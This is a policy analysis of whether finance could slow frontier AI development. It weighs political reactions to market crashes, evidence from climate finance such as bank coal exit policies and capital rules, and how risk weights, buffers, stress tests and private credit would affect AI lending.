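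Leicht and Ellen both expect a crash to make the public more skeptical of warnings about powerful AI and to give opponents of AI companies more influence. Ellen thinks campaigners could turn public anger into strong limits, but Leicht fears that it would produce populist rules that do little about catastrophic risks, while experts who understand those risks lose their influence. Leicht advises people who predicted rapid progress to keep quiet for a while after a crash, which is when Ellen would want them to campaign hardest.

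The main factual dispute is how politicians and the public would react. If lawmakers wanted strict limits on AI companies but no longer believed in powerful AI, Ellen's strategy might work and Leicht's preferred policies might fail. If lawmakers lost interest, neither approach would achieve much.

Critics already doubt the motives of companies that ask for a slowdown. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. A credit squeeze would make that suspicion more believable.

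*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers a different charge, that the warnings are meant to raise share prices, but some of its evidence applies here too. Many AI leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to finance. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Lawmakers who hear only from company executives may not know this.

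### How have lawmakers reacted to crashes?

Crashes have often led to major laws, but usually about finance. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, more than three years after the crash of 1929. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened rules on company accounts, in July 2002, only weeks after WorldCom revealed its fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act followed in 2010, nearly two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. These laws support Ellen's view that companies lose political power after a crash. But they dealt mainly with practices that had cost investors money or threatened the financial system.

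Lawmakers have been slower to regulate the technologies themselves. Congress created a federal regulator for railroads in 1887, fourteen years after the panic of 1873, largely because farmers and merchants objected to freight prices. In May 2000, soon after internet shares began to fall, the Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law. By October 2001, under a new chairman, it no longer wanted one. The change of president was probably a bigger reason than the crash, but the crash did not guarantee new internet rules.

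If this pattern holds, an AI crash would be more likely to lead to rules on hidden debt than to limits on dangerous training runs. Campaigners for such limits would have to show how the two were connected or give lawmakers another reason to act.

The selloff of November 2026 is a poor test of whether a market fall increases support for AI regulation, because fear of regulation helped cause it. Democrats had just won Congress and planned bills to require independent tests of advanced models and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). An October poll had already found that most voters wanted new government rules for AI, so that support did not result from the selloff.

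Democrats were still interested in regulating AI after the fall, though. In the middle of the month, it was still a priority for the incoming Congress, according to McQue's *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). In early December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that they still wanted to prevent serious harm. This counts a little against Leicht's prediction, but the fall was milder than the crash Leicht had in mind. Even after the selloff on November 5, Nvidia's shares were only 2.6 percent below their price at the start of the year, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

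Rahman (2026) reports in *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* that Trump blamed the fall on the Democrats' victory. Neither Ellen nor Leicht discusses this kind of reaction. If voters came to believe that talk of AI rules had reduced their savings, a crash could make lawmakers less willing to regulate, even if they took the dangers seriously.

### When would a delay help?

An unplanned delay is most likely to make AI safer if funding for safety work does not fall. Donors could prepare by selling some of their AI shares before a crash and saving the proceeds to fund several years of grants. Developers could promise their safety teams a fixed share of staff and computing power, although a company close to bankruptcy might break that promise.

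The delay would also have to affect all the leading developers. If OpenAI slowed down but Google did not, the most capable models might arrive almost on schedule, and OpenAI might take more risks to catch up. Google and Anthropic are among the developers least exposed to a credit squeeze, so this condition may be the hardest to meet.

Governments would need to use the time, and a delay of several months gives them little. Trump will be president until January 2029 and has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules. Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, though Democrats might attach AI rules to bills that have to pass every year. From January 2027, their committees can also make executives testify under oath. Lawmakers could use a short delay to pass a testing requirement they had already drafted, but if they started only after credit tightened, lenders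 might return before they finished.

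## Did climate finance steer capital away from fossil fuels?

Climate campaigners have tried to slow the fossil fuel industry by urging investors to sell its shares, banks to stop lending for coal, and regulators to make fossil fuel loans more expensive. Banks' coal policies had the clearest effect, leading coal companies to borrow less and close some power plants early. Share sales barely changed what fossil fuel companies paid for capital, and broader climate pledges by banks moved loans without reducing emissions. Fossil fuel companies as a whole still raised plenty of money. The world's 65 largest banks committed $8.7 trillion to them over ten years, according to Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual report by campaign groups.

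### Why selling shares does so little

When an investor sells a company's shares for ethical reasons, another investor buys them, and the company neither gains nor loses cash. The sale can still lower the share price, because the remaining investors have to hold more of the industry and would lose more if it did badly. A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, so some of its projects no longer earn enough to go ahead.

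*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models a polluting company that cleans up only if doing so costs less than the penalty it pays through a higher cost of capital. With realistic numbers, green investors had to control more than 20 percent of funds before any polluter would reform, but at the time they controlled at most 10 percent.

The effect depends on how much capital joins the boycott, how many companies it targets, and how closely those companies' returns follow the rest of the market. In the standard model of portfolio choice, the relationship is:

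rise in cost of capital = *k* × *g* / (1 − *g*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *g* is the fraction of capital that joins the boycott, and *k* is larger for a bigger or riskier industry. The correlation *ρ* is 1 if the boycotted shares move in lockstep with all the others. The last term is then zero, because other investors are willing to swap one kind of share for the other.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimated these factors for the United States in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. Socially conscious investors held less than 2 percent of stock market wealth and avoided about a quarter of companies, whose returns closely followed the rest of the market. The boycott therefore raised the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or $440,000 a year on $10 billion of shares. The table uses the formula to scale up that estimate, keeping the other factors unchanged.

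| Share of capital in the boycott | Rise in cost of capital, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 |
| 20% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.86 |

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that a boycott would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. The threshold in Heinkel and colleagues' older model was 20 percent, partly because they were looking for the point at which the first polluter would reform. Share prices hardly moved when companies joined or left the index that the largest social index fund follows, which also suggests that boycotts have little effect.

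### Coal companies and their banks

A bank is harder to replace than a shareholder because it may have lent to a company for years and know its finances well, while a new lender would have to learn them. Coal companies also rely heavily on debt that banks supply or arrange. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, estimate that the banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided 60 percent of the industry's debt financing.

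Some of these policies were much stricter than others. Wells Fargo ruled out only mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays also refused companies that earned more than half of their revenue from coal, and planned to lower that limit to 10 percent after 2030. By 2020, 73 percent of the banks would not finance a new coal power plant for a new customer. Only 19 percent would refuse an existing customer that wanted a general loan for a power project and earned at least a fifth of its revenue from coal, according to Green and Vallee.

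Green and Vallee scored the strictness of each policy and checked which banks each coal company had used before the policies existed. They then compared companies of similar size in the same country, some of which happened to have stricter banks. A company whose exposure to strict policies was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies) borrowed 20 percent less each year. In a later version of the research, the figure was about 15 percent.

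The policies affected power plants too. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed to them was 41 percent more likely to close in any given year. Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, so it is less likely that the strict banks simply had weaker customers.

The lost loans were hard to replace. When CONSOL Energy, an American coal company, renewed a $400 million credit line, nine banks left, including JPMorgan and Citibank, withdrawing about $280 million. Four of the remaining banks promised more and five smaller banks joined, but together they replaced only half of what the nine had withdrawn. Across the industry, lenders other than banks may have lent slightly more to the affected companies, but not nearly enough to make up for the lost bank loans.

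Green and Vallee first estimated that the policies had prevented one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions from coal plants between 2015 and 2021. That figure excluded emissions from whatever replaced the coal power. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowered the estimate to 0.62 gigaton, around 1 percent of what the world's coal plants emitted in those years, and world coal production was still growing.

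The policies might have achieved much more if more banks had adopted them. Green and Vallee contrast coal with Operation Choke Point, a campaign in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop payday lenders and some other businesses as customers. The campaign affected few banks, and the businesses fully replaced their lost funding elsewhere.

### Banks with broader climate pledges

*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) studied 27 banks that joined the Science Based Targets initiative, whose members promise to set emissions targets in line with climate science. The sample covered 2,216 companies in all industries between 2013 and 2018. It compared companies that had borrowed from one of these banks before 2013 with companies that had not, before and after the banks made their pledges.

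High emitters linked to one of the banks lost credit. If a company's emissions were one standard deviation higher, its total debt fell by 5.5 percent and its bank debt by 10.4 percent, relative to companies without such a link. Other lenders did not make up the difference. The banks mostly stayed out of loans instead of lending smaller amounts. The companies' interest costs rose by only about 2 percent.

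These companies invested less and shrank, but their emissions did not fall. Their profitability rose, which suggests that they dropped less profitable or longer-term projects and did not pay for cleaner equipment. Their environmental ratings also improved, mainly because they disclosed and communicated more. The banks don't seem to have trusted the better ratings, since they kept cutting lending to these companies.

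The evidence has some weaknesses. More than 80 percent of the companies were linked to one of the banks, so the comparison group was small. The effect on debt also lost statistical significance when Kacperczyk and Peydró compared companies only within narrow industries, although its size changed little.

The coal policies probably reduced emissions because they targeted a particular activity, and a coal plant stops emitting when it closes. By contrast, a bank can meet a broad pledge by lending more to companies that never polluted much.

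Large companies may also avoid the pressure. *Banking on Carbon* (Ivanov, Kruttli and Watugala, 2024) examined how banks treated high emitters when governments planned to make companies buy emissions permits. Banks charged these companies higher interest and made shorter loans, and lenders outside the regular banking system provided a larger share of the credit. But this mostly affected private companies, while publicly traded ones borrowed on much the same terms as before.

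A general credit squeeze can add to the pressure on high emitters. *Climate Risk, Bank Lending and Monetary Policy* reports that when monetary policy tightened in the euro area, banks cut lending to high emitters more than to low emitters.

### Can expensive capital increase pollution?

Even if campaigners raise a polluter's cost of capital, the company may respond by polluting more per dollar of revenue. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) studied more than 3,000 large companies between 2002 and 2020 and found this pattern among heavy polluters but not clean companies. When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, the dirtiest fifth of companies emitted 6.2 more tons of greenhouse gas per $1 million of revenue.

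Hartzmark and Shue's explanation is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, while a company that needs cash quickly can get it from its existing, dirtier methods. For example, Martin Marietta, which makes cement and other building materials, invested in cleaner production and cut its emissions per ton of cement by about 8 percent between 2016 and 2019. If investors had made its managers worry about the company's survival, they might have skipped those investments.

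A company that pollutes more per dollar of revenue can still pollute less in total if it shrinks. Martin Marietta emitted about 1,000 tons per $1 million of revenue, so another 6.2 tons would be a 0.6 percent increase. Its total emissions would still fall if revenue dropped by slightly more than that. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would reduce total emissions. Their finding is therefore a bigger problem for investors who want polluters to clean up than for those who want them to close.

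A heavy polluter might cut its emissions if investors offered it cheaper capital for doing so. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable funds rarely offered this incentive. The funds favored companies that made large percentage cuts, which are easy when emissions are already low, and kept avoiding heavy polluters that had cut many more tons.

### Capital rules for fossil fuel loans

Banks can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient, but they have to follow capital rules. According to 2° Investing Initiative's *The Green Supporting Factor* (2018), the European Parliament and Commission were considering two ways to change those rules. A "supporting factor" would reduce the capital that banks need for clean loans, and a "penalizing factor" would increase it for polluting ones.

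In 2020 Finance Watch, a Brussels group that campaigns for financial reform, proposed a much stronger rule, a risk weight of 1,250 percent for loans to new fossil fuel projects. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, a bank would have to fund the entire loan with shareholders' money. Finance Watch argued that the rule would protect financial stability as well as the climate, because new fossil fuel projects could become worthless if governments met their climate goals.

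*Green capital requirements* (Oehmke and Opp, 2025) uses a model to show that a milder penalty can reduce lending to clean companies instead of polluters. Suppose a bank has $100 million of capital and must hold capital equal to 8 percent of each loan. It lends $500 million to polluters and $750 million to clean companies. Regulators then raise the requirement for the polluting loans to 12 percent, so those loans need $60 million of capital instead of $40 million. If they are still the bank's most profitable use of capital, and it can't raise more, it will keep them and cut its clean lending by a third, to $500 million.

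Regulators could set a much higher capital requirement for polluting loans, but a very profitable polluter might still get funding. They could also lower the requirement for clean loans until those loans displaced the polluting ones, but that would leave banks with less protection against losses. Oehmke and Opp conclude that capital rules may fail to cut emissions, or may do so only by weakening financial stability.

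They do see an indirect benefit. A government may hesitate to tax carbon heavily if the tax would bankrupt fossil fuel companies and the banks that lend to them. If banks have enough capital to survive those losses, the threat of a tax is more believable.

Other models give conflicting results for pollution. In *Banks Markets and the Color of Finance*, higher capital requirements on loans to polluters push some of them from banks to the capital market, where they invest more, and pollution rises. In *How can green differentiated capital requirements affect climate risks?*, Dafermos and Nikolaidi (2021) found that raising capital requirements for polluting loans and lowering them for green loans could slow global warming. The results depend heavily on whether polluters can easily find other lenders.

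Some evidence comes from Brazil, which in 2017 began requiring large banks to include social and environmental risks when they assessed how much capital they needed. Those banks moved credit away from sectors exposed to those risks, especially long-term loans to small companies. Smaller banks, which were exempt, lent more to the same sectors.

Regulators elsewhere mostly chose milder measures. European banks must assess their climate risks and plan for them, but the European Union's latest bank capital law, which took effect in 2025, has no general requirement to hold extra capital against fossil fuel loans. Hungary's central bank let banks hold less capital against some green loans. In the United States, bank regulators withdrew their climate-risk guidance for large banks in October 2025. No major banking center has adopted Finance Watch's rule.

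Some opponents feared where such rules would lead. When a Bank for International Settlements publication supported a penalty for loans to polluters, FedFin, an American policy analysis firm, asked whether regulators would next use capital rules against sexism.

### What became of the banking alliance?

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was the largest attempt to get banks to act together. It began in 2021 with 43 members and grew to more than 140. Each promised to align its lending with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning that the activities it financed would add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they removed. The promise may have changed little. Kacperczyk and Peydró cite research by Sastry and colleagues that found limited evidence of changes in members' lending.

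American politicians attacked the alliance anyway. Texas passed a law in 2021 against state dealings with financial companies that boycotted the energy industry, and West Virginia barred five large firms from state banking contracts in 2022. That October, 19 state attorneys general began investigating six big banks over their membership in the alliance. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the investment managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal output.

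The six largest American banks left the alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before President Trump returned to office. Canadian and Japanese banks followed, and then HSBC, Barclays and UBS. The alliance weakened its rules in April 2025 to keep its remaining members, but it closed in October. In August 2025, Trump ordered regulators to act against banks that refuse customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

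Leading banks continued to weaken their climate policies in 2026, and in some cases dropped them, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026). The Transition Pathway Initiative judged in *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) that banks were still at an early stage in supporting the shift to a low-carbon economy, more than a decade after the Paris climate agreement. Sibaja and Sward (2026) argue in *World Bank and IMF’s lack of climate action could make countries bystanders* that American pressure has also made both institutions do less about climate change.

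A smaller alliance of export credit agencies has kept growing. These agencies, which usually have government backing, help companies finance and insure foreign sales. Their portfolios with net-zero commitments rose 58 percent to $376 billion, according to Sustainability Online's *Net-zero committed portfolios up by 58%, NZECA report finds* (2026). That total can rise because agencies extend their pledges to more of their business, so the increase doesn't prove that they have moved money away from fossil fuels.

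### How does AI compare with coal?

Coal was an unusually good target for lenders, and frontier AI differs from it in several ways.

| | Coal | Frontier AI | Finance lever on AI, compared with coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Gas, wind and solar power | Few for the most capable models | Weaker |
| Measure of harm | Tons of greenhouse gas | None that experts agree on | Weaker |
| Expected returns | Declining in many countries | High | Weaker |
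| Use of a funded site | A coal plant burns coal | A data center can train models or serve customers | Weaker |
| Number of major funders | Many banks | Fewer lenders and guarantors | Stronger, if they agree |
| Need for new money | Plants can run for decades | Chips age within years | Stronger |

It was easier for the power industry to give up coal because a utility that couldn't get a loan for a coal plant could often borrow for a wind farm or gas plant instead. Green and Vallee think this is why the drop in borrowing they measured was concentrated among coal miners. A frontier developer could earn money from its existing models, but its investors are mostly paying for better ones, so it would try harder than a utility to replace a lost lender.

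Coal's harm was also easy to measure, since a bank could check how much of a customer's revenue came from coal and refuse to lend to anyone above a limit. Computing power is the closest equivalent for AI, but some models advance the frontier with much less of it than others. If lenders relied on safety ratings instead, developers might improve their ratings through better communication, as the polluters in Kacperczyk and Peydró's study did.

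High expected returns are probably the biggest obstacle to steering capital away from AI. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because plenty of other investors will fund it instead. Investors who expected coal to decline had little reason to replace the banks that left, whereas private credit funds already compete to lend to AI projects. A share boycott would have even less effect. If AI companies made up half of the stock market and nothing else in Berk and van Binsbergen's formula changed, a boycott by 2 percent of investors would raise the companies' cost of capital by less than 0.01 percentage points.

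AI scaling has a small number of lenders and guarantors, so campaigners would have fewer institutions to persuade than they did with coal. This makes restricting finance more promising as a way to slow it. But guarantors such as Google profit from AI, so they have strong reasons to keep financing available.

AI companies also need new money more often because their chips age quickly, while a finished coal plant can run for decades without another large loan. A long refusal to lend would therefore hurt AI companies that rely on borrowing sooner than it would hurt coal companies. Coal policies and emissions rules had stronger effects on small or private companies than on large or listed ones.

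Hartzmark and Shue's finding has a parallel in AI, since a developer short of cash may spend less on testing. Expensive capital might still reduce the overall danger if it made the largest training runs smaller, just as a polluter's total emissions can fall even while it emits more per unit of output.

The political risks would be similar. Banks that agreed among themselves not to fund a developer could face antitrust investigations, and Trump's order protects lawful businesses, which include AI companies. A bank that set its own policy would be safer from an antitrust case, but the developer could more easily borrow elsewhere.

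Bank capital rules might help AI safety indirectly, as Oehmke and Opp suggest they could help climate policy. A government may be reluctant to halt dangerous training runs if doing so would ruin AI companies and the banks that lend to them. Banks with more capital could absorb the losses on those loans, so a rule adopted purely for financial stability could later make a strict AI law easier to enforce.

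## Could bank capital rules slow lending to AI projects?

Regulators could make banks hold more capital against AI loans. A moderate increase would add only about half a percentage point to the interest rate, and a large one would push borrowers toward private credit funds, which bank capital rules do not cover. When Switzerland and the United States tried to limit certain kinds of bank lending, some of the lending moved to other lenders.

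### How much would a higher risk weight cost?

A loan's risk weight and the bank's capital requirement determine how much of the loan the bank must fund with capital. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors and bondholders do, so a higher risk weight raises the bank's costs. If it passes the full cost on to the borrower, the relationship is:

rise in loan rate = capital requirement × rise in risk weight × extra cost of capital over debt

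Suppose a bank lends $1 billion to a data-center developer. Its capital requirement is 13 percent, and capital costs it eight percentage points more than debt. Raising the loan's risk weight from 100 to 150 percent increases the required capital from $130 million to $195 million. The extra $65 million costs the bank $5.2 million a year, so the loan rate rises by 0.52 percentage points. Raising the rate by three percentage points would require a risk weight of nearly 390 percent.

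The table shows how the result changes if capital costs five or ten points more than debt instead of eight.

| Risk weight | Capital required | Rate rise, 5-point gap | Rate rise, 8-point gap | Rate rise, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $130 million | None | None | None |
| 150% | $195 million | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 250% | $325 million | 0.98 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 390% | $507 million | 1.89 | 3.02 | 3.77 |

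Nobody can observe this gap directly. The Bank of England assumed a gap of about ten points in 2015, but noted in its December 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that the gap may have narrowed because banks now pay more interest on their debt. The true effect could also be smaller than the formula implies. A bank with more capital is less likely to fail, so its own lenders may accept a lower interest rate.

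Half a percentage point is small compared with the rise of almost two points in yields on the safest data-center bonds over about ten months in 2026. In the earlier example of a $10 billion project with $8 billion of debt, the owners had about $62 million a year to spare. An extra 0.52 points would cost them about $42 million a year. A risk weight of about 175 percent would use up the full $62 million, but only if banks supplied all the debt and the tenant refused to pay more rent.

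A capital rule would slow lending more if banks were unwilling to raise new capital. A bank with $130 million of capital set aside for AI loans could lend $1 billion at a risk weight of 100 percent but only $667 million at 150 percent.

Some banks might not need extra capital at first if regulators raised the risk weight for AI loans. Banks must also meet a leverage requirement, which sets a minimum amount of capital for their total assets regardless of how risky each loan is. The Bank of England found that this was the stricter requirement for three of the seven major British banks. Those three would need more capital only once their risk-based requirement exceeded the leverage requirement.

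### Which loans would count as AI lending?

A regulator could define AI lending by the borrower's industry, the collateral or the purpose of the loan. An industry definition could cover companies that earn most of their revenue by renting out computing power. CoreWeave would qualify, but Amazon, which also runs shops and warehouses, might not. If the rule applied to loans secured by AI chips, borrowers could offer buildings or customer contracts as collateral instead.

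Defining AI lending by purpose would work better for special-purpose vehicles than for hyperscalers' general borrowing. Each vehicle usually owns a single project, whereas a hyperscaler that borrows for general purposes doesn't have to tell its bank which building the money will pay for. International standards set a risk weight of 130 percent for loans to many projects under construction and 100 percent once the projects are running. Regulators could create a similar category for large data centers.

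Guarantees would weaken a rule based on any of these definitions. International standards generally let a bank apply the guarantor's risk weight to the guaranteed part of a loan. If Google guaranteed a neocloud's debt, the bank could treat much of the loan as a loan to Google. Regulators would have to exclude AI loans from this treatment or accept that borrowers with rich guarantors would largely escape the rule.

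The right definition also depends on the regulator's aim. To protect banks, a regulator would put high risk weights on the loans most likely to default, such as a loan to a neocloud with short customer contracts, even if its chips were used for medical research. To slow dangerous scaling, the regulator would target loans to data centers for the largest training runs. The tenants of these data centers may be among the richest companies in the world, so the loans can be fairly safe for a bank. A risk weight high enough to discourage them would be hard to justify based on the bank's likely losses.

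### Buffers, exposure limits, stress tests and guidance

A sector buffer raises the capital requirement for one kind of lending without changing the risk weights. Regulators could apply one to AI lending using any of the definitions above. They could not target AI lending with the ordinary countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones, because it applies to all types of lending in a country. Britain's version covers only loans to British borrowers, so raising it would not affect a London bank's loan to a data center in Texas. An increase normally takes twelve months to take effect.

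Exposure limits cap what a bank can lend to one borrower or a group of closely linked borrowers. The international limit is 25 percent of a bank's Tier 1 capital, its highest-quality capital. A bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital could lend up to $25 billion to one group. Guaranteed loans can count toward the guarantor's limit, so the rule can restrict a bank whose AI loans all depend on Google or Oracle without regulators having to define AI lending. But a borrower can get around one bank's limit by borrowing from several.

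France has used both tools on large, highly indebted French companies. From 2018, its largest banks could not lend more than 5 percent of their capital to any one of these companies. In 2023, French regulators replaced that limit with a 3 percent capital buffer on the banks' biggest loans to them. The regulators defined the group by debt and interest costs, which appear in company accounts. A similar rule for heavily indebted data-center owners would be practical, but it would not cover a frontier developer with little debt of its own.

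In a stress test, regulators calculate how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis. In the United States, a large bank's losses in the test help determine its capital requirement. Regulators could target AI lending by including a sharp fall in the value of chips and data centers, with the heaviest losses on loans that depend on a few AI tenants. Banks with many such loans would then need more capital. After the first annual American stress test in 2011, the tested banks made a smaller share of very large mortgages and approved fewer applications for them. Banks with weaker capital cut back more.

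Supervisors can also issue guidance on the loans they consider unsafe, without setting a capital charge. For AI, they might object to a loan that matures years after the tenant's contract ends, or that relies on old chips keeping their value. Guidance would be quicker than changing a capital rule and could target particular practices. Banks could still fund frontier training whenever the loan was sound.

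### Swiss mortgages

Switzerland was the first country to activate a countercyclical buffer under the international rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. It limited the buffer to home mortgages because regulators worried about a housing boom. In February 2013, the government told banks to hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of their risk-weighted Swiss mortgages by September. In January 2014, it raised the rate to 2 percent.

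Basten and Koch (2015), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, studied the first step using data from an online mortgage platform. Each household submitted a request, and several banks responded with binding offers based on the same information. This let Basten and Koch separate changes in what banks offered from changes in who wanted a mortgage.

They first estimated how much the buffer should cost. A mortgage of 1 million Swiss francs with a typical risk weight of 40 percent required 4,000 francs of extra capital. If capital cost ten percentage points more than debt, the extra capital would cost the bank 400 francs a year, equivalent to 0.04 percentage points on the loan's interest rate.

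Banks with little spare capital, and banks that specialized in mortgages, raised rates more than their competitors did. The later version of the study, *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (2020), put the difference at 0.08 percentage points. That is twice the rough estimate for a single loan, perhaps because the buffer also applied to existing mortgages and banks recovered some of that cost from new customers. The more affected banks slowed their mortgage lending and rebuilt their capital, but overall market growth did not slow significantly.

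The buffer therefore moved mortgages toward stronger banks, which helps financial stability, but it did little to restrain the housing boom. It also didn't discourage the riskiest loans. Mortgages that were large relative to the value of the home already had higher risk weights, so the buffer added more to their cost, but Basten and Koch found no sign that banks raised rates on them by more. Slightly higher risk weights for the largest AI projects might likewise fail to steer banks away from them.

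The Swiss result doesn't prove that a much stronger rule would fail. The first buffer required extra capital equal to 0.4 percent of a typical mortgage. Raising the risk weight from 100 to 150 percent in the AI example requires extra capital equal to 6.5 percent of the loan, about 16 times as much. A higher requirement would restrain affected banks more, but it would also give borrowers a stronger reason to borrow elsewhere.

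The Swiss buffer also affected lending it did not cover. Auer, Matyunina and Ongena (2021), in *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending*, compared banks that held many mortgages with banks that held fewer. The buffer led the more exposed banks to increase lending to companies, including large ones that borrowed from groups of banks. The increase was largest for small and risky companies, although they also paid higher interest and other costs. If regulators raised capital requirements for mortgages or another large sector, banks might lend more to AI projects.

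### American leveraged loans

Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often because an investment firm borrowed heavily to buy them. In March 2013, three American bank regulators issued guidance meant to keep banks from making the riskiest of these loans. They warned that debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization was a concern in most industries.

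Banks changed little until regulators clarified their guidance in November 2014. Regulated banks then made a noticeably smaller share of risky term loans. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large banks under close supervision. Supervisors could question those banks about individual loans, so the banks had reason to take the guidance seriously even though it set no capital charge.

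Some of the lending then moved to nonbanks, lenders that don't take deposits and aren't subject to most bank rules. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had looser lending standards than banks. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. Banks may therefore have stopped making some risky loans directly while financing the nonbanks that made them.

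This is a closer precedent for AI than Swiss mortgages or coal, because the borrowers were large companies that investment funds wanted to lend to. But the study of leveraged loans can't be used to estimate how much of the banks' AI lending could be replaced by private credit funds.

### Regulators have been easing capital rules

The Bank of England warned about AI debt and announced the end of its review of bank capital in the same report on November 26, 2026. According to Dow Jones, the Bank expected hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-center operators together to issue more bonds in 2026 than the British government. It also expected AI companies to need even more money in 2027.

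Britain's bank regulator planned to consult on lower capital requirements for major banks' domestic lending. Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reports that the change would bring these banks' overall requirement in line with the Bank of England's benchmark of about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Bank had lowered that benchmark from 14 percent in December 2025, and it warned that going much further would threaten financial stability.

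The measures Britain proposed during 2026 would together lower banks' capital requirement by about half a percentage point, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). They would free at least £8 billion of capital, which could support about £175 billion of new loans if banks used all of it for lending, or about £22 of loans for every £1 of capital. The same £8 billion would support far less lending to AI projects, about £62 billion at a risk weight of 100 percent and a capital requirement of 13 percent.

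The Bank did not link the easing to AI finance, and banks might use the freed capital for mortgages or pay it out to shareholders. Lower requirements for British lending would not reduce the capital a bank needs for a loan to an American data center, but they could leave the bank with more capital to support such a loan.

American regulators have gone in the same direction. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr calculated that recent changes and proposals would reduce required capital at the eight largest banks by 6 percent, or $60 billion. Barr had voted against every reduction that applied to large banks. The changes also made stress tests less severe, and Barr warned that the tests would be less likely to keep up with new risks, which could include losses on AI loans.

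Proposals from March 2026 would cut the risk weight on loans to companies from 100 to 95 percent for banks outside the largest group, according to congressional testimony by the bank-risk consultant Mayra Rodríguez Valladares (Rodríguez Valladares (2026), in *Prioritizing Main Street*). In the $1 billion example, this would reduce the required capital by $6.5 million and the loan rate by 0.05 percentage points. The change is too small to speed up AI construction noticeably, but a regulator trying to slow construction would raise the risk weight instead.

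Rodríguez Valladares doubts that lower requirements would increase lending, and expects banks to use the freed capital for dividends and share buybacks instead. The eight largest American banks had already returned $46 billion to shareholders in the first quarter of 2026. If capital doesn't limit bank lending now, a small increase in requirements wouldn't limit it much either. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) found that capital had not significantly constrained British bank lending overall.

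Other European authorities have been more cautious. The European Central Bank (2026) announced in November that capital requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027. In *Globale risici understreger behovet for at fastholde robustheden i den finansielle sektor* (2026), Denmark's central bank described large exposures to AI as a significant risk and called on banks and other financial firms to remain resilient.

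All of these authorities were trying to protect the financial system. Barr and Rodríguez Valladares want stronger capital rules for banks in general, but neither argues for a special capital charge on AI loans or presents capital rules as a way to slow AI development.

### Would other lenders replace the banks?

How much a capital rule slows AI depends on how much lending banks cut and how much of it other lenders replace. Suppose banks provide half of all AI debt and a new rule leads them to lend a third less to AI projects. If nobody replaces those loans, total AI lending falls by about 17 percent. If private credit funds and bond buyers replace three-quarters of them, total lending falls by about 4 percent. These shares are illustrative, since much AI debt is private.

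Private credit usually costs more than a bank loan. The Bank of England explains that banks can fund most of their lending with cheap deposits, so their overall funding costs are probably lower than those of private credit funds, even with capital rules. But the difference has narrowed in recent years, partly because some funds have borrowed more. If a fund were only slightly more expensive than a bank, an increase of half a percentage point in the bank's loan rate could make borrowers switch.

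Banks may also finance the funds that replace them as lenders. Suppose a private credit fund lends $1 billion to a data-center developer and borrows $600 million of it from a bank. In the United States, the bank's loan to the fund can have a risk weight as low as 20 percent if other investors would take the first losses. At a 13 percent capital requirement, the bank would then need about $16 million of capital. If it lent the full $1 billion directly, at a risk weight of 150 percent, it would need $195 million. By lending to the fund, the bank makes a smaller loan and takes less risk, but the developer still gets its $1 billion.

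Banks already lend heavily to other financial firms. Barr reported that American banks' credit commitments to these firms passed $2.6 trillion in the second half of 2025. The Bank of England has seen a similar change in Britain, where banks do less direct lending to risky companies and more lending to the funds that finance them. To keep AI lending from avoiding the higher capital charge this way, regulators would need to apply the charge to bank loans that fund AI projects indirectly. Banks would then have to find out how each fund was using their money.

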